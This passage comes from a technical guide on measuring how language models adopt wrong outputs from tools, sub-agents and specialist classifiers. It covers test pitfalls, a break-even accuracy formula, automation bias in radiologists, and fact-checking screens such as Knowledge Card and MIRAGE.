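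An instruction to verify automated findings against the image lowered the rate for the tool from 83.3% to 50.0% in Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% in Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero in Sonnet 5. None of these changes was significant after correction. Rewording the sentence about the radiologist had some effect on Opus 5, whose rate ranged from 53.8% to 76.9%.

All these results come from 20 cases, though Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251. The four models all came from one company and ran with different reasoning settings. The direction of the difference is fairly convincing because it never reversed, but the percentages are too uncertain to use for planning.

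### How such tests mislead

A model sometimes never sees the false result because it doesn't call the tool that would return it. In the radiology test, Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 eligible cases, and the main figure includes the other 7 as resistance. Leaving them out raises Sonnet 5's adoption rate from 20.0% to 37.5%. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, assigned false results to 248 runs on math problems, and 27 of those runs never called the tool that would have returned them.

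An error recorded in the log may not be a real error. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) rechecked 3,319 recorded alterations from a test on data tables and flagged 204 as faulty. Some had changed only part of a number, and others had replaced 0 with −0.0. In a small follow-up with data on penguins, all four altered outputs they examined still contained the right answer alongside the wrong one.

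Counting only the questions where the false answer reached the model can also distort comparisons, because a change to the system may change which questions those are. In the search test by Yang and colleagues, adding one instruction seemed to lower GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate from 72.0% to 56.1%. On the questions where the false answer reached the model both with and without the instruction, the rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%.

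A second problem is that the error may disappear when the receiver repeats the call. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi altered at most one result per run, so a repeated call could return the true value. When they required the models to reconsider their answers, accuracy on the affected problems returned to 100%, from 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. But in 11 of 55 such runs, the model repeated the same call and would have received the true value even if it had not detected the error.

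Tao and Yin isolated this effect by giving a model a second attempt at 24 tasks, twice each, after it had read false data. When the second attempt used correct data, the model got 48 of 48 right after a fresh start and 47 of 48 when reviewing its earlier work. When it received the same false data again, it got none right either way. An out-of-date provider will be just as wrong on the next call, so a test of that fault has to repeat the error every time.

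Where the false item appears also matters. Many earlier tests put a false passage straight into the prompt, which is easier than altering a working tool. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on six models. In the third condition, they put the content under the heading "Context".

| Provider | Adoption through the tool (%) | Adoption from the user's message (%) | Adoption under a "Context" heading (%) |
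|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Sub-agent | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Code executor | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The simpler test would have given roughly the right answer for search and sub-agents, but it would have shown almost no problem for the code executor. The difference may not be due to the channel alone, because the prompt in the tool condition included an instruction to use the tool to solve the problem. A model that receives a number in a message has no such instruction and can work out the answer itself.

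In the radiology test, by contrast, the tool was the less persuasive channel. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks and models, but together they show that no simple rule predicts which channel persuades a model more. A tester therefore has to use the same channel and instructions as the finished system.

The automated grader can also make mistakes. Tao and Yin found that their original scoring program missed 64 of 193 answers that human readers judged correct. A repaired version matched human judgments on 192 of 200 new runs. In the search test by Yang and colleagues, the automated judge matched human judgments on 98.5% of 200 answers, but it missed 3 of the 31 cases in which the model adopted the false answer.

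Summaries were harder to grade. Three people labeled 155 of them, and for 29 summaries each person chose a different label. Yang and colleagues excluded those 29 before calculating that the judge agreed with people 94.4% of the time, so that figure applies only to the clearer cases.

Finally, models don't always behave the same way twice. In Kraishan's travel-booking tests, two runs with no added fault agreed only 63.3% of the time. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi ran some of their problems three times and got the same outcome in 57 of 60 combinations of model, problem and condition. All three exceptions involved false results, so outcomes may vary most in the runs that matter most, those with false results.

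### Planted errors and natural ones

A tester who plants an error knows the correct answer, can give the same error to every model, and can vary one feature at a time, such as the sign of a number. This makes planted errors good for comparing receiving models and for finding out which kinds of error they adopt. Planted errors can't show how often a provider is wrong, and they often resemble its real mistakes only loosely.

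The search test by Yang and colleagues, for example, removed the right answer from the results, whereas a real search often returns pages that disagree, which gives the receiving model a reason to look further. A working code executor runs the program correctly and doesn't multiply its output by 1.4, so the mistake is more likely to be in the program.

Planted errors also fall evenly on easy and hard questions, while real ones probably cluster on hard questions, where the receiving model is least able to notice them. This last difference would make the measured rate too low, but the first would make it too high, so there is no simple correction.

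Only a few studies have measured the effect of natural errors. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that answers questions about images using tools for reading text and finding objects. In 309 cases, the model had the right answer before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The model's answer became wrong in 43 of these cases (13.9%).

When the researchers instead inserted a false report that a visible object was absent, the model's average probability that the object was present fell to 0.142, compared with 0.993 after a true report. This measure differs from the one used for natural errors, some of which may have been irrelevant to the question. The figure for natural errors is also rough, because two rounds of automated labeling disagreed on 35% of the cases. Still, the contrast suggests that testing with blunt, planted contradictions can overstate how readily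 a receiving model adopts ordinary errors.

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found that a language model almost always deferred to a real specialist model. The specialist was a trained network that sorts research papers into 40 subjects, partly by their citation links. It was often wrong, and in the hardest group of papers it was right only 30% of the time. The receiving model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, gave the same answer as the specialist in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases, so it repeated almost all of the specialist's errors.

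The specialist also produced a score meant to flag doubtful labels, but on 83% of the questions the receiver made a single call, read the label and stopped. The receiver was a small model, a few generations old, and its instructions encouraged it to consult the tool. It was also less accurate alone than the specialist, so copying the label was usually the better choice.

Adoption rates for natural errors range from about 14% to nearly 100%, depending on the receiver, the provider and the instructions. A rate measured on someone else's system is therefore a poor substitute for testing one's own.

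The most realistic false answers for this test are the provider's own errors. Whenever a check against known answers finds a wrong output, the tester can save it and later return it unedited in step 4. For faults in the inventory that are too rare to collect, such as an X-ray of a disease the classifier doesn't cover, the tester can plant errors with wording copied from the provider's real output. It's best to report results for the real and planted errors separately, since the receiving model may reject one kind and adopt the other.

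## Measure the provider and decide whether to connect it

An excellent provider can improve the answers of a receiving model that copies nearly everything, but even a fairly cautious model can give worse answers with a poor provider. Before connecting a provider, testers therefore need to compare its accuracy with what the receiver gets right on its own.

### Test on the cases the provider will meet

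The best test cases are a random sample of the requests the receiver sends, because questions that testers make up are usually cleaner and easier. If the system isn't in use yet, testers can give the receiver real user questions, save the requests it writes and sample from those. For *n* cases and a measured accuracy of *r*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). At 90% accuracy, that is about 6 percentage points with 100 cases and 3 with 400.

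Each case needs a correct answer, or label, that doesn't come from the provider or a similar model. Later events often give the most trustworthy labels. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, describe a British trial of CAD, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. There, a biopsy or a clear result at the next round of screening had confirmed every diagnosis.

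Where no such outcome exists, several experts can label each case and resolve their disagreements. Nath and colleagues tested VILA-M3 on 1,962 chest X-rays that four radiologists had labeled in this way. They also used MIMIC-CXR, a much larger collection whose labels mostly come from software that extracts them from the written reports and makes mistakes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect provider will score only 95%.

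A good result should also hold up on data from another site or a later period. In earlier evaluations, the CAD tool's sensitivity, the share of cancers it marks correctly, was around 90%. In the British trial it was 75% (45 of 60 cancers). The organizers had deliberately included 20 cancers that routine screening had missed, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the tool worked worse in Britain. Neither figure would be a safe prediction for a clinic with a different mix of patients.

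Testers can rerun a fixed set of cases whenever the provider changes, which will catch a faulty update. They also need new cases, because an out-of-date provider will keep getting the old ones right.

### Averages hide failures

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the British trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. The tool had correctly marked 36 of the 40 cancers that routine screening had detected, but only 9 of the 20 that screening had missed, so it was less reliable on the cancers where readers most needed help.

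The chest X-ray classifiers in VILA-M3 have an even larger gap. On one public collection, their F1 score, which penalizes both missed findings and false positives, was 87.9 for lung opacity, 50.4 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 11.6 for fractures. The average, 50.0, is close to the pneumothorax score but far from the other two.

A provider's average accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a provider is right on 95% of common cases and 40% of rare ones. If 10% of the cases are rare, its accuracy is 89.5%. At a specialist hospital where 30% are rare, its accuracy drops to 78.5%, although the provider hasn't changed.

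Testers can use the error inventory to decide which groups to examine, such as children, rare diseases or very recent events. It's best to choose them before seeing the results, since some group will always look bad by chance. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. The CAD tool was right on 4 of the 15 cancers that human readers found hardest, or 27%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 55%. Testers can collect extra cases from rare groups, then weight each group by its real share when they calculate the overall figure.

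### Calibration and the Brier score

Many providers attach a confidence score to each output. The scores are calibrated if outputs with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. To check this, testers can sort the outputs into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share of its outputs that were right.

The Brier score puts the quality of the scores into one number:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

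*p*ᵢ is the confidence in output *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that output was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0. A provider that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25, however often it is right. The table compares three imaginary classifiers that each answered ten questions and got seven right.

| Confidence scores | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | No, since only 70% were right | 0.25 |
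| 0.7 on all ten | Yes | 0.21 |
| 1.0 on five, all right; 0.4 on five, two of them right | Yes | 0.12 |

All three have the same accuracy, but only the last helps identify which answers to doubt. The Brier score depends on both calibration and this ability to separate good answers from bad ones, so the bands are worth checking as well as the total. Calibration can also fail at a new site. If a disease is half as common there, a score of 0.8 will probably overstate the chance that a patient has it.

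### The break-even accuracy

A provider can fix an answer that the receiver would have got wrong, or spoil one that it would have got right. Let *b* be the receiver's unaided accuracy, *r* the provider's accuracy, *o* the override rate from the test with planted errors, and *g* the share of the receiver's errors that a correct output from the provider fixes.

| | Receiver right unaided (*b*) | Receiver wrong unaided (1 − *b*) |
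|---|---|---|
| Provider right (*r*) | Answer stays right | A share *g* of answers become right |
| Provider wrong (1 − *r*) | A share *o* of answers become wrong | Answer stays wrong |

If the provider's errors are unrelated to the receiver's, the change in accuracy is the repairs minus the spoiled answers:

gain = *r*(1 − *b*)*g* − (1 − *r*)*bo*

Setting the gain to zero and solving for *r* gives the accuracy at which the provider makes no difference:

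break-even *r* = *bo* / (*bo* + (1 − *b*)*g*)

If the receiver copies every output, *o* and *g* are both 1 and the break-even accuracy is *b*, so the provider helps only if it is more accurate than the receiver. The 7-billion-parameter model that Wang and Vemuri tested came close to this, agreeing with its specialist about 98% of the time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family agreed only 60% of the time, so a larger receiver isn't necessarily more independent.

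When correct outputs fix the receiver's wrong answers more often than false outputs spoil its right ones, *o* is smaller than *g*, and a provider can help even if it's less accurate than the receiver. If the provider's outputs rarely change the receiver's answers, *o* and *g* are both low, and the gain will be close to zero at any provider accuracy, even when the break-even point is low.

### Three worked cases

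The values of *b* and *o* below come from tests by Yang and colleagues and Roy and colleagues. The break-even figures are rough calculations from those values, and neither group reported them.

| Provider and receiver | *b* | *o* | *g* | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code executor, average of 14 models | 0.853 | 0.335 | 1 | 66% |
| Web search, average of 14 models | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.87 | 44% |
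| Radiology tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.833 | 1 | 88% |

For search, *g* comes from six models that were wrong on 45.3% of questions unaided and 5.8% with correct search results, so correct results repaired about 87% of the errors. With a correct code executor, the same models were right 99.8% of the time, which makes *g* almost 1. If every value comes from those six models, the break-even points rise to about 70% for code and 46% for search. For the radiology tool, *g* = 1 is an assumption that favors the tool.

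The models adopted search's errors more often than the code executor's, but search still has the lowest threshold because the models got so many of the questions wrong unaided. A sub-agent that reads long documents is a more extreme example. Its false reports had an override rate of 91.9%, but the models were right 40.3% of the time without it and 99.2% of the time with correct reports, so its break-even accuracy is about 39%. A high override rate is therefore not enough reason to reject a provider.

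In the radiology case, by contrast, Haiku had little to gain because it was already right on 90% of the images, and false findings cut its accuracy by 75 points. A tool that was right 85% of the time would lower Haiku's accuracy by almost 3 points, while one that was right 95% of the time would raise it by almost 6. These numbers are very uncertain because the 90% comes from 18 right answers out of 20. Given the 95% interval for that figure alone, the accuracy a tool needs to break even could be anywhere from about 64% to 99%.

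Averages across models also hide large differences between them. With the same code executor and *g* = 1, the break-even accuracy is about 38% for Muse Glimmer-30B and 90% for GPT-5.4 nano. Both models solve about 93% of the problems unaided, but nano is far more likely to abandon a right answer.

### What the formula assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the provider is as accurate on questions the receiver gets wrong as on questions it gets right. In practice, hard questions tend to be hard for both. If *r*₁ is the provider's accuracy where the receiver is right and *r*₂ its accuracy where the receiver is wrong, the gain becomes:

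gain = *r*₂(1 − *b*)*g* − (1 − *r*₁)*bo*

The next table applies this to 1,000 questions, using the values for the code executor. In every row, the provider is right on 800 of them, or 80%, which is well above the break-even accuracy of 66%.

| Where the provider is right | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often in both groups: 682 of 853 and 118 of 147 | 118 | 57 | 61 |
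| Mostly where the receiver is right: 768 of 853 and 32 of 147 | 32 | 28 | 4 |
| Mostly where the receiver is wrong: 656 of 853 and 144 of 147 | 144 | 66 | 78 |

When the provider and the receiver fail on the same questions, nearly all of the benefit disappears. Connecting the provider can even do harm, because a receiver is probably more willing to give up its answer on a hard question. If the override rate in the second row were 60% instead of 33.5%, the provider would spoil 51 answers and repair 32.

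The British mammography data suggest that shared errors are a problem. Povyakalo and colleagues divided the 60 cancers by how many readers had missed them. Without the tool, most readers were right about 90% of the time on the easier 45 cancers and 29% of the time on the harder 15. The tool was right on 82% of the easier cancers and 27% of the harder ones.

The formula also assumes that a correct output never makes a right answer wrong, that a false output does harm only when the receiver repeats it, and that the planted errors resemble natural ones. The last assumption can matter a great deal. For the planted code errors that kept the right sign, the override rate was about 50%, which raises the break-even accuracy to about 74%.

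The formula gives every mistake the same weight. If spoiling a right answer does *k* times as much harm as a repair does good, *bo* becomes *kbo*. With *k* = 5, the code executor would need to be right about 91% of the time.

### Providers that helped and hurt

Nath and colleagues tested VILA-M3 with and without its expert classifiers. The table gives average F1 scores on two public collections of chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 (three conditions) and CheXpert (five conditions). The last two columns show edema (fluid in the lungs), one of the CheXpert conditions.

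| Parameters | ChestX-ray14 without | With | CheXpert without | With | Edema without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 48.4 | 51.3 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 71.8 | 63.7 |
| 8 billion | 45.8 | 50.8 | 61.4 | 60.5 | 73.1 | 68.0 |
| 13 billion | 49.9 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| 40 billion | 47.1 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 68.3 | 63.7 |

Seven of the eight averages rose, but the edema score fell for three of the four models, probably because the classifiers alone scored only 50.5 on edema, far below any of the models. A weaker provider didn't always do harm, though. The classifiers scored 63.8 on enlarged hearts, lower than three of the four models scored alone, but all four models improved with the classifiers' help. Presumably the classifiers' mistakes on hearts were less like the models' own.

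The classifiers made almost no difference to written reports, changing a measure of clinical correctness by at most 0.3 points. Nath and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller changes in all these comparisons could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest connecting the classifiers for some conditions and leaving edema to the model.

In Knowledge Card, the form of the question determined whether passages from all the specialists helped Codex. They made it less accurate when it had to choose between two election candidates, but raised its accuracy from 55.1% to 83.6% when it had to name the winner without a list. The formula predicts this, because Codex alone made many more errors without a list, so the passages had more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to change.

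In another experiment, Feng and colleagues added five specialists one at a time to a system that used ChatGPT to detect misinformation. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false articles, was 80.1 with no specialists and reached 85.7 with four. Adding the fifth, trained on Wikipedia, lowered it to 76.5. But macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, rose with each added specialist, including from 73.1 to 75.3 with the fifth.

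Balanced accuracy and macro F1 can rank systems differently when one class is much smaller. Given 100 true articles and 900 false ones, one system might recognize 95 of the true articles but also accept 180 false ones, while another recognizes only 60 but accepts just 30. The first system scores higher on balanced accuracy (87.5 to 78.3), but the second scores higher on macro F1 (79.6 to 69.6). Anyone comparing them has to decide whether it is worse to reject a true article or accept a false one.

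Feng and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that adding specialists helps, and they don't explain the drop. Wikipedia had been one of the two most useful specialists when they added each one separately to Codex. One possible explanation is that Wikipedia passages pushed out better ones from the news specialist, since only three passages reach the receiver under their usual settings. Whatever the cause, a provider that helps on its own won't necessarily help when combined with others.

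### People given wrong automated advice

Researchers have studied the same problem in people for decades and call it automation bias. Alberdi and colleagues had 20 readers examine 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, together with the output of the CAD tool. They chose the cases so that the tool marked only 10 of the 30 cancers correctly. These readers recognized 52% of the cancers. Another 19 readers, who saw the same mammograms without the tool, recognized 68%.

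The difference was largest for cancers on mammograms where the tool had marked nothing. Readers with the tool caught 21% of these, compared with 46% for readers without it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. The groups were made up of different people who weren't randomly assigned, so part of the gap may have another cause. But the group with the tool included twice as many radiologists, so lower skill is unlikely to explain the gap.

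The readers also had little idea how bad the tool's output was, so their satisfaction can't substitute for measuring its accuracy. Five of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterward rated the marks as more useful than in the earlier trial, although the tool had missed far more cancers this time.

In that earlier trial, 50 readers examined 180 mammograms both with and without the tool, and the average effect was close to zero. Povyakalo and colleagues found that this average combined two opposite effects. The tool raised sensitivity on easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers, but lowered sensitivity on harder cancers by 14.5 points among the six most skilled. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results, so the exact numbers need to be confirmed with new data.

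Other studies disagree about whether skill protects people. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found that wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less than beginners. The first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

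By contrast, in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI's false alarms had no net effect on very experienced readers. They rated 63.3% of the scans with false alarms as unremarkable, with or without the AI. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 63.3% to 23.3% with the AI. The study was small, with nine readers and 20 cases.

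Evidence from everyday practice is less direct but covers many more patients. Fenton and colleagues studied more than 429,000 mammograms in 2007. According to Patient Care's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*, clinics that introduced CAD had more false alarms, and biopsies rose by 20%. Overall accuracy fell from 0.919 to 0.871 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Automated advice can improve one kind of decision and worsen another. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% but raised specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, by 28% and cut reading time by 38%. Cancer was far more common in the study than in real screening. Whether the benefits justify the lower sensitivity depends on how harmful a missed cancer is.

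It's also important to measure the final decision, not just an intermediate step. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors with wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, the trainees still changed the treatment plan to fit the estimate, which a test that scored only the categories would have missed.

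### Compare the system with and without the provider

The break-even formula is most useful early on, when testers have separate figures for the provider and the receiver. Once both systems are available, it's better to run the same cases with and without the provider and count the answers that change. Povyakalo and colleagues point out that the difference in accuracy is exactly the share of decisions the tool aided minus the share it hindered, even if the two systems make the same mistakes.

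Suppose a provider corrects 30 answers and spoils 18 on a set of 400 questions. The net gain is 12 answers, or 3 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the provider may have no effect or even do some harm. With 1,600 questions and the same proportions, the margin shrinks to 1.7 points and the gain is fairly certain.

Testers should also run the system twice without the provider to see how many answers change by chance. It's then worth reading the spoiled answers. If most of them concern one kind of question, as with edema in VILA-M3, the developer can connect the provider for all other questions.

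## Screen each item before it enters the context

Even a provider worth connecting will sometimes be wrong, and the receiver will repeat many of its errors. A screen reduces the number of errors that reach the receiver. It consists of one or more *checkers*, which are programs or models that judge each output and hold back the ones that fail. Screens also make mistakes, so a developer needs to know how many false items a screen lets through and how many true ones it discards.

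### Knowledge Card's three selectors

Knowledge Card gives an early example of a complete screen. In its bottom-up mode, three filters, which Feng and colleagues call selectors, reduce the specialists' passages from 75 to three per question.

The relevance selector uses a small language model called MPNet to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, known as embeddings. Texts about similar things get similar embeddings. The selector keeps the five passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's:

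keep *d*ᵢ if sim(enc(*d*ᵢ), enc(*q*)) is among the five highest values

Here *q* is the question, *d*ᵢ is a passage, enc is the embedding model, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Next, the pruning selector, a summarizing model, shortens the five passages so that text from several specialists fits into the receiver's context.

The factuality selector gives each passage two scores between 0 and 1. The faithfulness score *f* measures how well the short version reflects the original. For the evidence score *e*, the system searches Wikipedia, and a fact-checking model rates how strongly each retrieved document *t*ⱼ supports the passage. Only the best rating counts, and the final score *s* is the average of the two:

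*e* = the highest value of check(*d*, *t*ⱼ) over all *j*

*s* = (*f* + *e*) / 2

The system then keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores and draws from them at random. The chance of drawing passage *i* is:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ), where the sum covers only the *k* passages that survived the cut

Feng and colleagues added the random draw so that recent facts could still be selected, since existing fact-checking tools may not find support for them. In top-down mode, the system takes the passage with the highest score instead of drawing at random.

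Suppose three passages score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the top two are kept. Those two have chances of 57% and 43% of being selected, because exp(0.9) is 2.46 and exp(0.6) is 1.82. Without the cut, the three chances would be 44%, 32% and 24%. Most of the filtering therefore comes from the cut, since among the passages that remain, even a perfect score of 1 makes a passage only 2.7 times as likely to be selected as a score of 0.

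The design has some weak points. The cut is relative, so if all five passages are false, the highest-scoring ones still go to the receiver. Averaging also means that a faithful summary can make up for a false passage. An invented passage with a faithful summary could have *f* = 1 and *e* = 0.2, for a score of 0.6, and would beat a true passage with a clumsy summary, where *f* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.7 give 0.55. And because only the best rating counts, one supportive document is enough even if all the others contradict the passage.

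Feng and colleagues removed one selector at a time and measured how well the system detected misinformation. Performance fell in every case, most of all without the factuality selector. Letting more passages past the relevance selector also lowered performance. These tests measured the final answers, so they support the screen as a whole but don't show what share of false passages it caught.

Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that subjects with many Wikipedia articles tend to get higher factuality scores than subjects with few. New facts can score low too, so the selector is biased against the recent and obscure facts that a receiver is most likely to lack. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that looks up a claim before a model writes an article about it. The system rejected true claims when the evidence was slightly ambiguous or incomplete.

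### Relevance is not accuracy

Many systems filter only for relevance, but a false sentence can be just as relevant as a true one, so a high relevance score shouldn't be mistaken for a sign of quality. If the question is when a bridge opened, "It opened in 1932" and "It opened in 1923" are equally on topic, and their embeddings will be almost the same.

*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested whether retrieval models can pick the true answer to a question from among three copies with a single altered detail, such as "Wireless Bill" in place of "Telegraph Bill". The embedding models typically chose the true sentence 25–35% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The general language models they were built from scored 60–70%. Training for retrieval rewards a model for matching questions with passages on the same subject, and it seems to have greatly weakened these models' ability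 to recognize a fact.

The best embedding model scored 33.3% with four choices. When Wu and colleagues added 996 sentences from other questions, its score fell only to 26.6%. The model was apparently good at filtering out unrelated sentences but close to chance at choosing among related ones, and the same is broadly true of relevance filters. In another test, GPT-4.1 reworded the true sentences to look less like the questions. Accuracy dropped to about 30% on questions that two of the retrieval models had previously got right.

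A relevance filter can also pick a true statement that answers a different question. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of erlotinib, a cancer drug. One record lists how strongly the drug blocks the protein EGFR, at 2.3 nanomolar, and another lists 45.1 nanomolar for the protein HER2. The two records have nearly identical embeddings. The paper proposes switching to exact matching of the drug and protein names when several stored facts are this similar.

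Using a large language model as the relevance judge doesn't remove the problem. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) prompts its judge to ignore outside knowledge when scoring a passage. That makes sense for measuring relevance, but a judge that follows this instruction can't mark a passage down for being false, so truth needs a separate check.

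### What a checker's error rates mean for the items that pass

A checker can be measured by the share of true items it keeps and the share of false items it removes. Suppose a provider is right 85% of the time, and a checker keeps 90% of the true items and removes 80% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 items, 850 are true and 150 are false. The checker keeps 765 true items and 30 false ones, so 96% of what remains is true. It discards 205 items, about a fifth of the total, and 85 of those are true.

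In general, if *t* is the share of true items at the start, *h* the share of true items the checker keeps and *c* the share of false items it catches, then:

share true after screening = *th* / (*th* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*))

The rate *c* depends on the provider as well as the checker. A checker that learned from the same texts as the provider may accept the same myths, and one that searches the same outdated pages will find support for the same errors. If shared blind spots reduce *c* from 80% to 40%, the checker lets 90 false items through instead of 30, and only 89% of what remains is true. The checker would still discard 15% of the items, so it would appear to be working even though it let most of the false ones through.

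Screening also helps less when the provider is already very accurate. If 98% of the provider's items are true, then out of every 1,000 items the original checker removes 16 false ones and 98 true ones. This raises the share of true items from 98% to 99.5%, but discards about six true items for every false one.

The checks now in use differ mainly in what they need and which errors they let through.

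| Check | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against evidence | A reliable text on the same point | Small errors in mostly copied text; errors that the evidence shares |
| Entailment between passages | Several independent passages | Falsehoods that many passages repeat; omissions |
| Agreement across samples | A provider that can vary its answers | Errors the provider makes every time |
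| Provider's confidence | A score for each output | Confident errors |
| Exact checks | A rule, a formula or a second calculation | Wrong values that look plausible |

### Checking claims against evidence

A fact-checking system usually splits the output into single claims, finds a document that bears on each one, and has a model decide whether the document supports the claim. Most published error rates are for the last step. The main benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets in which people have labeled claims as supported or unsupported by a given document.

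*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) ran two fast commercial checkers on all 29,320 test claims. Hobbs and Hinson also tested their own system, which their company sells and which combines those two checkers with a frontier model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) gave 495 claims to Jev, a cheap model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last two columns of the table apply each checker's rates to a provider that is right 85% of the time.

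| Checker | Supported claims kept (%) | Unsupported claims caught (%) | True among items passed (%) | Items discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Hinson, fast checker A | 89.1 | 66.6 | 94 | 19 |
| Hobbs and Hinson, combined system | 81.9 | 77.2 | 95 | 27 |
| Do Rosario and Atef, Jev | 81.8 | 76.8 | 95 | 27 |
| Do Rosario and Atef, GPT-6 Astra | 73.4 | 85.9 | 97 | 35 |

The two studies used different samples and averaged their results differently, so comparisons are safest within each pair. The shares of supported claims that Jev and Astra kept are calculated from the paper's totals.

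No checker in the table is as good as the imaginary one that keeps 90% of true items and catches 80% of false ones. Checkers that make fewer errors of one kind mostly make more of the other. Jev scored 73.3 and Astra 73.8 on the benchmark's usual measure, which averages the keep and catch rates for each dataset and then averages across datasets. Yet Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%, so a developer who looked only at the average could pick the checker that lets through many more errors. Jev costs about 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra costs $8.93.

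The kind of text matters even more. One of the datasets pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, which resemble a sub-agent's report. Fast checker A caught only 37% of the unsupported summaries, and the combined system caught 58%. The combined system got 15 summaries right that checker A got wrong, eight of them because it read the summary one sentence at a time. AI agents sorted these cases, and no person checked them. The sample is small, with 57 unsupported summaries, but it is plausible that a checker that reads a whole summary at once can easily miss a single wrong detail.

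*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) had found related weaknesses in five earlier checkers. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording came mostly from the document. They also rejected many true claims that used different wording. The newer combined system still has the second weakness. It kept only 65% of the supported claims in a dataset of heavily reworded one-sentence summaries.

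Some checkers also fail on long documents because they have to split them into pieces and compare the claim with each piece separately. If the evidence is spread across two pieces, neither supports the whole claim, and the checker wrongly rejects the claim.

Godbole and Jia also compared two checkers with similar scores, 77.4 and 76.2. On 5 of 14 datasets, the checkers agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. Replacing one checker with another that has a similar score can therefore change which true items the receiver loses.

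Some apparent errors by fact-checking models are faults in the benchmarks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. Correcting or removing these raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4. The score of MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but its rank fell from second to fifth among nine models. It did worst on claims that require several steps of reasoning.

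The corrected scores may be somewhat too favorable, though. Seo and colleagues checked a label only when at least one of four language models disagreed with it, so a wrong label that all four accepted would have stayed in the data. The actual performance of current checkers probably lies between the raw and corrected scores.

A larger limitation is that all these tests measure whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. When the evidence is wrong, as with the source behind Grokipedia's claim about 22 million tweets, even a perfect checker will pass the error. In real use, the system also has to find the right document first, and a failed search can make a true claim look unsupported.

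### Comparing passages with each other

If no trusted document is available, a screen can compare the provider's passages with one another. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for web passages with an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

The system treats each sentence as a claim and looks for pairs from different passages that share many words. The entailment model gives each pair a support weight and a contradiction weight. Each claim also has a score of its own, based mainly on how many other claims support it, with small additions for the website's reputation and the retrieval score. The system then looks for a set of claims with a high total value:

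value of a set = sum of the claims' own scores + sum over pairs of (support − contradiction)

It starts with all the claims and removes them one by one as long as a removal raises the total. If three pages state that a bridge opened in 1932 and one states 1923, it will usually remove the 1923 claim. Finally, if too many of the remaining claims still contradict each other, or if they come from too few websites, the system passes none of them to the receiver, which then answers from memory.

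To test this, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite web passages so that each contained at least one factual error. The table shows average factuality scores out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini as the receiver on four sets of questions. It scored 75.9 with no passages.

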